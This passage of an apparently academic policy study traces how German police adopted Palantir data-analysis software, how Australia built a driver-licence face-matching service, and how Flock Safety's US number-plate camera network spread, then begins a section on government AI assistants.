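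Without analysis software, an officer has to search each system separately and compare the results by hand. Palantir's platform brings the data together and searches all of it at once. If a witness to a burglary noted a number plate, an officer could enter it and find the owner, then an older case in which the owner is named alongside a known burglar, then a prison record showing that this burglar was in custody on the night of the crime. Each of these facts was already in police files. The software saves time, and it can also reveal connections that nobody would have looked for.

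All four Länder use or plan to use versions of Palantir's Gotham. Hesse's version is called hessenDATA, North Rhine-Westphalia calls its version DAR, and Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg call theirs VeRA, short for a "cross-procedural research and analysis platform". According to Baden-Württemberg's ministry, the version it ordered cannot use AI. The case is still relevant to AI because the first police laws for such software were broad enough to permit self-learning systems.

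### Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia buy first

Hesse set out to buy Palantir's data analysis software after a series of Islamist attacks in Europe. A committee of inquiry of the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, later traced the purchase from a trip by officials to the United States, through a preliminary review in November 2016, to its transfer from the state criminal police to the Frankfurt police in April 2017. Hesse justified the purchase by particular urgency, which procurement law accepts as a reason for skipping an ordinary tender. It treated the purchase as temporary, but its police still use the software nine years later.

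Hesse created the specific legal basis after the purchase. It amended its police law on 4 July 2018 to let the police use such analysis software, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation that challenged the law in court.

North Rhine-Westphalia began a trial of Palantir's platform in 2020. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the interior minister, Herbert Reul, has compared the platform to a jigsaw whose pieces include firearms records, population registers and the police's own databases. The police use it on terrorism, organised crime, homicide and sexual violence against children, and they also analyse material from social media. The Land will pay Palantir €39 million over the contract. Its parliament added a specific power to the police law in 2022, again after the purchase.

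### A Bavarian contract open to everyone

Bavaria held a Europe-wide tender. It surveyed the market, then negotiated with the bidders in several rounds, making the tender documents more specific after each one, according to the government's answer to the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag. Bidders had to name a reference customer, which favours companies whose product is already used by a police force or similar body. In March 2022 the state criminal police chose Palantir, the only bidder to meet all the criteria, according to the press release *Herrmann* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2022). The interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised that an independent institute would check the source code and that the police would not introduce the system until the state parliament had agreed.

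Bavaria's contract with Palantir is a framework contract for the whole country. The federation and the Länder, which run a joint programme called P20 to modernise police IT, decided early on that it should have an opening clause. The clause lets the federation and every Land's police order from Palantir without their own tender, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 09.12. bis 11.12.2025* (2025). Each decides whether and when to order. The contract also includes a separate right to a "Bundes-VeRA", a single order for all P20 members that only the federal interior ministry can place. Bavaria gets no discount or other benefit when others join.

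This arrangement is good evidence that Hesse influenced other Länder, but not that each Land simply copied the one before. P20 had already listed VeRA as a planned project, and the plan drew heavily on the platform that Hesse had been running since 2017, according to the detectives' union BDK. Bavaria ran the tender on behalf of a joint federal and state project, which a list of adoption dates would not show.

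The framework can also keep a supplier in place beyond the usual four-year limit on framework agreements, because the limit covers only the period in which public bodies may place orders, and the resulting contracts can run longer. Bavaria's own contract runs until April 2027 and can be extended by one year up to four times, so it could last until 2031.

### The judgment of 16 February 2023

Hesse and Hamburg had given their police almost identical powers to analyse stored data automatically. Hesse's police used the power thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had never used it. The Federal Constitutional Court examined only the part that allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes before there was a concrete danger, and found it unconstitutional in both Länder. The court's English summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis for the prevention* (2023),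 sets out the reasoning.

The court derives from the constitution's protection of personality a right to decide, in principle, what happens to one's personal data. Automated analysis interferes with this right in two ways. First, police reuse data they collected for another reason. They may do so for the same task and to protect the same interest. Reuse for another purpose requires that the data offer a specific lead on a comparably serious crime or danger, for which police could have been allowed to collect the data again. Stricter conditions apply to data from bugged homes and hacked devices. Second, combining the data can produce new knowledge, even a nearly full profile of a person, so the court required an additional justification for the analysis itself.

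How much justification the police need depends on how far the law lets them go.

| What the law allows | What the police may use it for | Danger required |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data and methods, deep insight into people's lives | Protecting life, limb, liberty or similarly weighty interests | An identifiable danger |
| Limited data and methods | Preventing crimes of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
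| Limited data and methods | Protecting particularly weighty interests | Possibly less than an identifiable danger |
| Only what officers could find by hand, more slowly, or only dangerous places without personal information | Purposes compatible with the original collection | Possibly no separate threshold |

An identifiable danger is an early stage of danger. Facts must already point to a particular kind of serious harm in the foreseeable future and to particular people, but the harm need not be imminent.

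The laws in Hesse and Hamburg had hardly any limits on data or methods. Officers could include people who had never been suspected of anything, search for mere statistical anomalies and, as the laws were worded, let a machine predict how dangerous somebody was. The strictest standard therefore applied, and neither law met it. Hesse's government argued that its police worked with a narrower concept in practice, but its law still failed, partly because even that concept did not require an identifiable danger. It also made no difference that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist, because the court judged the laws by what they legally permitted.

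However, the court accepted that automated analysis can be justified in principle. It found that the software could reveal signs of serious crimes that other methods would miss, and that no less intrusive method was equally effective. Parliaments could grant either a broad power with a high threshold for its use or a narrow power with a lower threshold. Although the judgment was a defeat, it also gave later buyers guidance on how to draft their laws.

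The court declared Hamburg's provision void but allowed Hesse's to remain in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the legislature might consider the power important for police work. In the meantime, officers in Hesse needed a concrete suspicion of a particularly serious past offence and had to expect similar ones. They also had to justify each use in writing and could not use data from telephone surveillance, undercover investigators and similar measures. This difference in treatment is the clearest sign in the case that existing use affects what a national institution does. The delay gave Hesse about seven months but did not change the standard its new law had to meet.

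### Police laws fitted to existing systems

Hesse's parliament passed a new version in the summer of 2023, before the deadline. Bavaria had bought its system eleven months before the judgment without a specific legal basis for using it. On the day of the judgment, Herrmann announced that he would prepare a provision for VeRA in the police law and said there was no date for its introduction, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

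The police started testing the system before that provision existed. The Social Democrats in the state parliament called the test unlawful and demanded that it stop immediately. The committee on internal security recommended rejecting their motion, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2024). Parliament then passed the legal basis in the summer of 2024, and the police began using the system regularly soon afterwards.

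Bavarian police used VeRA almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, including for property crimes, according to heise online's *Palantir*. Politicians had mostly defended the purchase by citing terrorism and the most serious crimes. The use of such a tool can therefore widen within a year of its introduction, even under a statute written to meet the court's requirements, because "considerable" crimes include more than attacks.

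North Rhine-Westphalia widened its police data analysis power at the end of November 2025. The new law lets police use most of the software's functions, up from only some before, according to a news report reposted on getquin, an investment forum. The repost is a weak source for a legal change, but other parts of the news report agree with the official record.

The Länder now have similar rules mainly because later laws had to follow the court judgment against Hesse's original text. Shipan and Volden would call this coercion from above rather than learning or imitation. As the first mover, Hesse still helped bring about this national rule, because its purchase and use of the software led to the complaint that the court decided.

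### Baden-Württemberg signs before it may use the system

Baden-Württemberg bought a system two years after the judgment, when the legal requirements were public. Its government decided on 23 September 2024 to introduce an analysis platform as part of a package of security measures. In October, the interior ministry told the police's technical department to order under Bavaria's framework contract. That contract already fixed the duration, termination rights and prices, so the buyer and supplier only had to settle the details of the IT system and data processing.

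Baden-Württemberg signed its contract with Palantir on 20 March 2025. Palantir's price list provided for a significant increase for any Land that ordered after 21 March, three years after the award to Bavaria. The government published its draft for a legal basis, section 47a of the police law, on 30 July, more than four months after signing. The parliament first debated the bill on 8 October and held a public hearing on 22 October, according to a committee report of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, and passed it in November. The report justifies the early contract by citing an urgent police need. The price deadline is a simpler explanation for the exact day, though both reasons may have applied.

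The usual theories of diffusion do not quite describe how this purchase spread. The Land did learn from others. Its officials met Bavaria's state criminal police, visited the Hessian police in Frankfurt and adopted Hesse's approach to vetting the supplier's staff. But a large part of the reason it committed €25 million before parliament had voted was probably that waiting would have cost more. A supplier can build such price deadlines into a framework contract and so shorten the time buyers wait for a law.

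| Land | Purchase | Specific legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 2017 | 2018; new version in 2023 after the judgment | Uses Palantir |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Trial from 2020 | 2022; wider version in November 2025 | Celonis replaces Palantir in 2027 |
| Bavaria | March 2022 | 2024 | Uses Palantir and expects to extend |
| Baden-Württemberg | March 2025 | November 2025 | Palantir's system not yet in operation |

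The contract did not oblige Baden-Württemberg to use the software, so parliament could still have refused, but the state would then have paid for software it could not use. Palantir may charge licence fees, quarterly and in advance, once it delivers the system, and the contract ends after five years even if the police have not started using it. The ministry expected to start in the second quarter of 2026, but as of 3 December 2026 the system was due to be ready by the end of the year, according to the Stuttgarter Nachrichten, a daily newspaper. If it is, the police will have it for little more than three of the five years.

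The governing parties, the Greens and the Christian Democrats, attached conditions after the contract was signed. On 29 July 2025 the cabinet ruled out Palantir's AI products and decided not to use its option to extend the contract. A parliamentary committee is to review the use of the system four times a year. The draft law listed which databases the police may join permanently and which data, such as that from seized phones or the vehicle register, they may add only for a single case. It barred connecting the system directly to internet services and using any data from bugged homes or hacked devices. The Land also started a project with Airbus Defence and Space and Schwarz Digits, the digital arm of a German retail group, to develop a European replacement.

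Politicians could therefore still shape the rule quite freely after the purchase. The conditions are less certain to last, because the contract still allows four extensions and a later cabinet can change its mind if the European replacement is late.

### The federal government keeps its options open

In 2023 Nancy Faeser, the Social Democratic federal interior minister, decided not to make Palantir's software the national police standard, which her ministry could have done with a single order. The opposition Christian Democrats asked the Bundestag to reverse the decision. At a hearing on 22 April 2024, Dirk Peglow, chairman of the police union BDK, said that the decision had astonished practitioners and would seriously affect the police's ability to analyse data (BDK, 2024). The union found the decision even harder to understand because a Fraunhofer institute, part of a large German research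 organisation, had checked the software for Bavaria. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 74. Sitzung* (2024) lists senior police officials from Bavaria and Hesse among the experts at the hearing, along with Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner.

The federal government could decline the nationwide order, as Faeser did, but the opening clause remained, and Baden-Württemberg used it a year and a half later. By then, officials who ran or had bought the system were among the people advising the Bundestag on it. They did not prevail, but their role shows one way early purchases can influence later national decisions.

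Her successor Alexander Dobrindt, of Bavaria's Christian Social Union, was sympathetic to Palantir, but in November 2025 his ministry said its review of analysis software for the federal police forces was not tied to a particular product, according to osna.fm's *Germany Rejects Exclusive Palantir Police Software Review*. By 2026 the government preferred a modular system and had put off a purchasing decision for the Federal Criminal Police Office, according to heise online's *Phantom Palantir*. The domestic intelligence service, also a federal body, bought software from the French company ChapsVision instead, as heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* reports.

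The federal government has followed the Länder in seeking automated police data analysis. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed that security authorities should be able to analyse data automatically, and that summer the interior ministry drafted powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Bavaria wants more than this, and in April 2025 Herrmann called for nationwide use of VeRA and for a federal provision allowing the police to use it to investigate past crimes, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's press release *Herrmann* (2025). The Länder cannot regulate such investigations themselves where federal criminal procedure law is exhaustive.

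A federal statute could not replace the Länder's own rules on preventing danger, but this limit existed before any Land bought the software and is not an effect of the purchases. The purchases may have changed the balance in the Bundesrat, however. North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg have six votes each and Hesse has five, for a total of 23 of 69. The four could not decide a vote alone, and the parties in their governing coalitions do not always agree on police powers, but they would need only twelve more votes for a majority.

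Other Länder have not adopted the function automatically. Lower Saxony's interior minister, Daniela Behrens, called Palantir "unmanageable" and ruled it out, according to heise online's *Palantir under pressure*. But the debate about the function continued there. In March 2026 a committee of the state parliament heard the data protection commissioner, Palantir and a police union on a Christian Democratic motion for real-time analysis across databases (Landtag Niedersachsen, *Sitzung des Ausschusses für Inneres und Sport*, 2026).

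### North Rhine-Westphalia changes its supplier

On 24 November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia announced that Celonis would replace Palantir. Celonis, a Munich company best known for software that analyses how businesses work, won a Europe-wide tender with a product called Lens. Its contract can run for up to seven years. The ministry had left open choosing Palantir again, according to the Grüne NRW's *Nutzung der Überwachungssoftware Palantir in NRW beenden*, a motion to a Green party conference. The motion gives October 2026 as the end of Palantir's five-year contract, while Monroy gives October 2027. A one-year extension would explain the difference.

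The ministry says it obtained the services on better terms than from the previous supplier, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a Bavarian weekly. Outsiders cannot yet check this because the costs, timetable and other contract details are still unpublished (Olav 2026, *Polizei NRW vergibt Datenanalyse-Software an Celonis*). The statement also seems to concern the purchase price. Reconnecting the databases, retraining the investigators and running two systems side by side would cost extra unless the new contract covers them.

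Even so, this is strong evidence against the claim that the first supplier becomes irreplaceable. In 2022 Palantir was the only bidder to meet Bavaria's criteria, and as late as April 2025 Herrmann saw no competitive alternative on the European market. Nineteen months later a Munich company won the contract in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous Land. Either the market had changed quickly, or North Rhine-Westphalia's criteria were different. The end of the existing contract made switching easier, as the model of switching costs would predict, because the Land needed a new contract anyway.

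Three things limit how much weight the award can bear:

- Celonis has won the contract but has not yet run the system for the police. It has about eleven months until Palantir's contract ends.
- France shows how long such a change can take. Its domestic intelligence service decided to move from Gotham to ChapsVision, but planned for several years of transition during which it would keep using Gotham, according to the press reports that Baden-Württemberg's ministry cites.
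- Palantir contests the decision. It criticised the award and warned of security risks, as Schmalenberg reports in *Palantir kritisiert Polizeisoftware-Vergabe in NRW an Celonis*. The parliamentary groups in Düsseldorf rejected the criticism, according to Schmalenberg. A supplier that has just lost a large customer has an obvious interest in such warnings, which does not make them false.

Bavaria's ministry, by contrast, wants to become more independent in the long run but considers VeRA indispensable until a German or European solution is available. In September 2026 it expected to need a one-year extension beyond April 2027. Baden-Württemberg is examining alternatives while it finishes installing Palantir's system. The Social Democrats there want to stop using Palantir at once, and the state's data protection commissioner, Tobias Keber, considers its use questionable despite the contract.

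None of the four Länder governments has proposed giving up the function. When Reul welcomed Celonis, he recalled that he had always refused to take the technology away from investigators. The Greens, his coalition partner, praised the switch as a gain in digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a state depends on, and the opposition parties claimed credit for the change. The political argument had largely been about Palantir rather than about joining the databases, so replacing the company ended much of it.

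### The dispute over dependence

The police and the interior ministries argue first that the software saves time. Reul says it brings together within minutes what investigators would otherwise need weeks to collect. Herrmann adds that it improves precision and shortens reaction times. The BDK argues that after serious crimes the public asks why the police did not know what was in their own files. The Constitutional Court accepted part of this reasoning when it found that automated analysis can reveal threats that would otherwise stay hidden. The number of searches shows that officers want the software, but it does not measure how many crimes the software has prevented. Ministers' praise and lists of solved cases cannot replace a comparison with forces that work without it. Such a comparison would be possible, since twelve Länder do not use the software.

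The ministries give a fairly detailed answer to concerns about foreign access. Baden-Württemberg's platform will run on police servers in Hesse's state data centre, inside the police network. Palantir's staff will not be able to enter the centre unsupervised or copy data out, and a Fraunhofer institute that examined the source code found no function for leaking data. These measures protect the data but do less to reduce dependence on Palantir, because the ministry also concedes that the police cannot operate such complex systems without the company's help when problems arise.

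Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain why the police accept this. Their IT has grown complicated over the years while the pressure to analyse more data has increased, and a finished platform solves both problems. But it also makes them newly dependent on the supplier, its technology and the structures that grow up around it. Those structures are the most relevant to national standards. North Rhine-Westphalia can change the company, but its working routines, training and police law now all rely on a joint search, so whoever wins the next tender will have to provide one too.

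Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, go further, doubting that a European supplier solves the problem. They argue that such software quickly becomes indispensable wherever the police use it, and that proprietary systems change police work from within, whatever country they come from. Some of the delays the software removes serve a purpose, because when an officer has to ask another department for data, someone else sees the request and can question it. On this view, the Celonis award leaves the main problem untouched. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society similarly says of the award that the core problem is automated data processing.

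However, a parliament can restore friction by law. Baden-Württemberg's draft requires a written, reasoned order from the head of the police authority, records of every step and random checks of who has searched for what. These controls depend on somebody acting on the records, and the Land had not yet finished its rules on access when it answered parliamentary questions in September 2025.

In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, Kelber (2026), writing after his time as commissioner, sees power shifting from citizens to the state and from the democratically controlled state to private companies. He accepts that the security authorities need better technology. He asks for clear red lines on its use, and for open systems that independent experts can check and that are subject only to European law. Choosing Celonis moves North Rhine-Westphalia closer to a system subject only to European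 law, but does not by itself set red lines or guarantee an open system that can be independently checked. Celonis is also interested in expanding what police software does. In June 2026 it announced a partnership to build a platform for AI agents, with policing among the intended uses (Celonis, 2026).

Parliaments also need to know what they are controlling. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, argues that a government can answer to parliament for its software only if it understands how the software works. Baden-Württemberg's ministry refused to show its parliament the contract, even in confidence. It cited police tactics, the company's trade secrets and a duty of secrecy in the contract, and said that Hesse's and Bavaria's contracts were also secret. Baden-Württemberg did not know the terms on which its neighbours had bought. Legislators therefore lack the most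 informative document when they have to write rules for a system already bought or decide whether the state can afford to leave it.

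## Case studies: driver licence photos in Australia and number-plate cameras in the United States

Each German police platform mainly searches the files of its own Land, so one Land can drop Palantir without affecting the others. By contrast, when many governments pool their records in one system, every new member makes it more useful to the rest. Australia has been building such a system from driver licence photos since 2017, by agreement between its governments. In the United States, a national network of number-plate cameras grew out of separate contracts between police departments and one company, Flock Safety.

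### Checking a face against a licence

Australia's states and territories issue its driver licences, the photo documents people use most to prove their identity there. Only about half the population has a passport, according to the Parliament of Australia's research digest on the bill that became the 2023 Act. A national face-checking service therefore needs these licence photos.

Face matching software takes measurements from a photo, such as the relative positions of facial features, and stores the result as a template, a set of numbers it can compare with other templates. A one-to-one check tests whether a person is who they claim to be. For example, when someone uses a licence to open an account, the software compares a photo she takes of her face with the photo on that licence record. A one-to-many search compares a photo of an unknown person with all the records to find similar faces.

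One-to-many searches produce more mistakes than one-to-one checks. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a one-to-one check would accept an impostor once in 100,000 attempts, but a single search of five million licences would produce about 50 wrong matches. Police might investigate any of those people.

Since 2009, Australia's Document Verification Service has compared the written details on a document with the issuing agency's record and reported whether they match. Companies have been able to use it since 2014. Petrie's briefing for members of parliament, *Identity-matching Services Bill 2019 and Australian Passports Amendment (Identity-matching Services) Bill 2019* (2019), describes its weakness. Criminals can put their own photo on a copy of a real person's licence, and the service will still confirm the details because they are genuine.

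### The agreement of 2017 and the first uploads

Australia's federal government planned a face matching service before any state had supplied licence photos. A council of federal, state and territory ministers noted the plans in October 2014, and the federal government announced A$18.5 million for the work in September 2015. The service was to start with one-to-one checks between federal agencies and add one-to-many searches later. The Face Verification Service, which does the one-to-one checks, opened in November 2016 with citizenship photos.

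On 5 October 2017 the federal, state and territory leaders signed the *Intergovernmental Agreement on Identity Matching Services* (COAG, 2017). Their regular forum was the Council of Australian Governments (COAG). The states agreed to send copies of their licence photos to the National Driver Licence Facial Recognition Solution, a database run by the federal government. Each state decides who may use the photos in its own partition of the database, while the federal government holds the facial templates centrally. All the governments promised to use their best endeavours to pass or keep laws that allow the sharing.

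The agreement also provided for a Face Identification Service for one-to-many searches by police and security agencies. They could use it to investigate any offence with a maximum penalty of at least three years in prison, and for other purposes such as identifying people in connection with major events.

Queensland legislated first, in March 2018, partly because it was about to host the Commonwealth Games. Other federal and state laws were not yet in place, so its police could search only about 8 million images instead of the 46 million they had expected. According to press reports that Petrie cites, the police could not identify any of their 16 "high-priority targets", and halfway through the Games they opened the system to ordinary policing.

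Tasmania, Victoria and South Australia were the first states to upload licence photos to the national face matching database, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Drivers Licence Photos* (2020). By March 2020 the database held 430,113 licences from Tasmania and 1,310,352 from South Australia. The department's figure for Victoria is missing a digit, but the total was probably about 5.2 million. iTnews' *Three states complete national face matching database upload* reports that each state could at first use only its own data, so national searches were not yet possible.

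| State | Law on sharing | First upload | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | New act, March 2018 | None by March 2020 | Not signed by June |
| New South Wales | New act, November 2018 | None by March 2020 | Bill to join introduced in August |
| Tasmania | Amended licensing regulations | December 2018 | Data removed; not signed by June |
| Victoria | Existing law | August 2019 | Signed; connecting |
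| South Australia | Existing law | December 2019 | Signed; checks expected late in the year |
| Western Australia | In place by 2023 | None by March 2020 | In use since December 2025 |

Queensland and New South Wales legislated early, passing special acts in 2018, but neither had joined by mid-2026. Western Australia legislated later, but its residents were the first who could prove their identity with a licence photo in myID, the federal government's identity app. When the NSW Government introduced its bill to join, it mentioned that Western Australia and South Australia were already connected. Like Canberra's references to its neighbours' phone-detection cameras, this shows that the state knew what others had done, but not that it acted because of them.

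### The 2019 bill and the 2023 Act

The 2017 agreement gave nobody legal authority to share photos, so the federal government needed its own act. Its first bill lapsed before the 2019 election, and it reintroduced the same text that July. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which has members from both major parties, reported in October. Its chair, a member of the governing Liberal Party, presented the findings to the House (Hastie 2019, *Parliamentary Speech*). The committee supported the bill's aims but recommended redrafting it, because most of the safeguards were in agreements and explanatory documents rather than in the bill. The governments of Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, which had both signed the 2017 agreement, said the bill went further than the agreement.

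The government never passed a revised version. Mark Dreyfus, who had welcomed the committee's report while in opposition (Dreyfus, 2019), became attorney-general after the 2022 election and introduced a new bill in September 2023.

| Subject | 2019 bill | Committee in 2019 | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence photo database | Allowed | Supported the aim | Allowed |
| One-to-one checks | Allowed, with possible access for companies | Supported the aim | Allowed, including for companies, normally with express consent |
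| One-to-many searches | Allowed for identifying unknown people | Asked for "reasonable, proportionate" functions | Allowed only to protect people with legally assumed identities |
| Agreement binding the users | Not required by the bill | Law should require one | Required, with minimum terms and yearly audits |
| Oversight | Yearly report to Parliament | Yearly report | Yearly report and yearly assessment by the Information Commissioner |

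The government limited one-to-many searches to protecting people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. This went further than the committee, which had not asked for a ban on police searches. The new bill also dropped three services included in the 2017 agreement. One would have searched for drivers with licences in several states, another would have let each state analyse its own photos, and the third would have let agencies exchange identity data regularly.

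The *Identity Verification Services Act 2023* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) requires organisations that use face checks to take reasonable steps to destroy photos taken for a check once they no longer need them. They may not use the information for advertising or to build a profile of a person, or rely on a match as the only evidence of a person's identity in a court case against them. A state that supplies photos must be able to limit how others use them. For organisations under the federal Privacy Act, breaking these terms counts as an interference with privacy. Information Age's *Identity verification bill passes with 38 changes* (2023) reports that the government accepted 38 amendments, mostly on privacy, to win the opposition's support.

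Some safeguards were not added to the contracts promptly. *Identity Verification Services (IVS) Assessment of the Attorney-General's Department*, by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, found that the agreement in force in June 2024 did not clearly include the duty to destroy photos or a government's right to limit the use of its data.

### What the existing systems closed off

Parliament had little choice but to let the document service continue. Government agencies and 2,353 private organisations ran 121.5 million document checks in the year to June 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2023–24*. The Digital Transformation Agency told a Senate inquiry that the economy relied on the identity services every day and that they needed a legal basis (Parliament of Australia, *Key issues*). Dreyfus presented the bill as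 a way to ensure their "continued operation". Ending document checks would have forced banks and phone companies to find another way to check their customers, so Parliament attached conditions instead.

The licence photo database was much easier to change. The Act accepted existing state agreements only if they met its new requirements, and those with the three early states did not. *National photo licence recognition system set to go live in 2025* (iTnews, 2025) reports that Tasmania's data has since been removed and that nobody could use Victoria's or South Australia's for identity checks until those states signed new agreements. Both had signed by June 2026, two years after the main provisions took effect. The interruption did little harm because no outside agency had come to depend on the photos. In Hesse, where police already relied on their analysis software, the Constitutional Court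 gave the state time to replace its law.

There was a good argument for keeping the database. Passports alone would have left half the population unable to prove their identity with a face check, and that would have been true even if no state had uploaded anything.

Parliament also did not give police a search service. No agency used the Face Identification Service in the year to June 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2024–25*. But the database could technically match one photo against all the others, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Driver Licence Photos to Be Incorporated into Federal Biometric Facial Database* (2026) points out, so a later parliament could allow police searches by amending the Act. The Act does not stop state or territory police from searching their own images. The Northern Territory's police loaded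 about 100,000 of theirs into a face recognition system and identified around 300 people in an early 2015 trial.

The supplier is the least fixed of the three things that can harden. In December 2022 the federal government signed a contract that moved management of the database from NTT to Fujitsu, though the matching software came from a third company, Cognitec. The contract was worth A$37 million at first and later A$50 million. The function, one-to-one checks, is now well established and still growing. The Attorney-General's Department's *IVS Newsletter* (2026) announced that private organisations would get access to face checks later in 2026 and that proof-of-age cards were being added. South Australians cannot opt out of having their photos in the database, though an organisation needs their consent for each check, according to Service SA's *National Driver Licence Facial Recognition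 Solution*.

The rule is national, but it could still change. A statutory review due by June 2027 is considering fines for users who break their agreements and a revision of the 2017 agreement, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Terms of Reference*.

### Who wanted the system first

A single case cannot show what would have happened without the early states, but it can show the order of events, and documents may show whether officials' reasons matched the theory. In Australia, the order counts against the claim that early states set the national standard. The federal government had a plan in 2014, funding in 2015 and a working face service in 2016. The first state law followed in March 2018 and the first upload in December 2018. Federal agencies wanted the system from the start, and the states supplied photos for a design that already existed.

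This rival explanation accounts for only part of the outcome. If federal agencies had got what they planned, police could now search licence photos for unknown suspects. The committee stopped the broad bill, and the states slowed the database by not signing. The Australian Capital Territory limited its participation in the 2017 agreement from the start, refusing to join the search for duplicate licences. State governments therefore influenced the national system mainly by withholding consent, rather than by going first.

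Phone-detection cameras spread from New South Wales to five other jurisdictions within just over five years, without a federal plan or an agreement between governments. By contrast, eight years after all nine governments signed the agreement on licence photos, only Western Australia's photos were in use. Each government could decide alone to buy cameras, because they catch drivers in its state whether or not neighbouring states have them. But a state gains little from uploading its licence photos until there is a federal law and others use the photos.

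The lack of a shared database also makes the cameras easier to change. Queensland could replace Acusensus without affecting Victoria's fines. Each state can rewrite its rules on its own, so this de facto national standard does little to constrain a federal parliament.

### How police contracts became a number-plate network

Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, rents its cameras to police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads the number plates and records features such as colour, make or a roof rack. An officer can search for a plate or a description, or ask for an alert when a wanted car passes. Flock normally deletes the records after 30 days.

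Each police department signs its own contract and chooses who else may search its cameras: nobody, particular departments, its whole state or the whole country. A department that wants to search nationwide must let the other departments that do so search its own cameras. This condition turned local purchases into a national network without any national decision. If every department has 20 cameras, the eleventh to join gains access to 200 others, while the 4,001st gains access to 80,000 for the same rent. This is a coordination effect, and it gives Flock an advantage that Acusensus does not have. A rival with better and cheaper cameras may still be unable to offer as many places to search.

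Flock says that more than 5,000 police agencies use its system. Independent figures come from the system's audit logs. When an officer searches nationwide, every department whose cameras are covered gets a record of the search in its own log, so a small town's log can show searches by police across the country. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025.

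Police mostly describe the cameras as a tool against car theft and violent crime and for finding missing people. The company's claim that it helps solve about a tenth of reported crime comes from its own research. The logs document other uses as well:

- *Immigration.* In May 2025 the news site 404 Media examined the log of Danville, a city in Illinois. It found more than 4,000 searches that local and state officers had made for federal agencies or for reasons that seemed connected to immigration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock.
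- *Abortion.* That same month a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that EFF obtained later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging her.
- *Protests.* EFF found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with political demonstrations in 2025.

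It is unclear from these examples how common such searches are, because officers often give only a vague reason, such as "investigation". But the examples show that a department could not predict how others would use its cameras when it signed the contract. The cameras came to be used for more purposes without any new purchase or vote in the towns that owned the data.

### State laws and city cancellations

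Some states had restricted such sharing before the reports of 2025. California has barred its agencies from giving plate data to agencies outside the state since 2016, and Illinois has prohibited sharing it for immigration or abortion enforcement since 2024. Even so, the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced in August 2025 that an audit had found that US Customs and Border Protection had access to his state's data. California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for continuing to share plate data with other states.

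A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 limits the purposes for which police may search plate data and requires them to delete it after 21 days unless they need it for a case. California's legislature passed new limits on storage that autumn, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them.

The laws and the publicity changed the network. During 2025 Flock removed Illinois, California and Virginia from its nationwide search, and in August it paused pilot projects with federal agencies. Where a state's law was specific and its officials checked compliance, the company restricted searches across that state's border. Searches among departments elsewhere continued.

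Cities can instead cancel their contracts. Austin let its contract lapse in June 2025. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract that August, and when Flock reinstalled cameras it had taken down, the city covered them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed in December, and Santa Cruz, California, in January 2026. Mountain View, also in California, switched its cameras off in February after learning that federal agencies had had access without its approval. By then NPR had counted about 30 places that had cancelled their contracts or switched off their cameras since the start of 2025.

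Thirty cancellations are less than 1% of Flock's police customers. Cancelling removes a city's own cameras from the network, but its residents still pass cameras in the next town, at shopping centres and on private estates. The city's police also lose the searches they could run elsewhere. Leaving therefore has drawbacks for a single department, even though it rents the equipment and has nothing to write off. But the cancellations show that individual towns could still reverse their choice of supplier.

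The rival explanation that fits Australia fits Flock less well. Federal agencies wanted plate data early, and the Drug Enforcement Administration had run its own plate-reader programme since 2008, but no federal plan created Flock's network. Local departments bought the cameras, the company set the terms for sharing, and federal agents then asked local officers to run searches. This sequence is closer to the claim that local adoption creates a national system, except that the company's design contributed more than copying between departments did.

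Congress has passed no general law on plate readers, so this case cannot show whether national lawmakers would copy or tolerate the network. It does suggest that a federal rule would be fairly easy to carry out. Flock removed three states from its nationwide search by changing its software, whereas a German federal law on police analysis would require changes to several separately installed platforms. When one company supplies a national network, it has a strong interest in opposing limits, but lawmakers can apply those limits in a single place.

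## AI assistants bought by state governments and school systems

An AI assistant that summarises files and drafts letters gives an official in Bremen much the same help however many other governments use it, whereas Flock's cameras become more useful to each police department as others join. By Arthur's theory, competing assistants should therefore coexist more easily than competing camera networks. Governments in all three federations have introduced assistants since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and so far they have not settled on one product.

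### What can be swapped

*Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026) compares seven AI assistants and platforms in German administrations. It was written for the IT Planning Council, where the federal and state governments coordinate their IT. The study divides a complete system into three layers: the interface that staff see, the services behind it, and the language model with the machines that run it.

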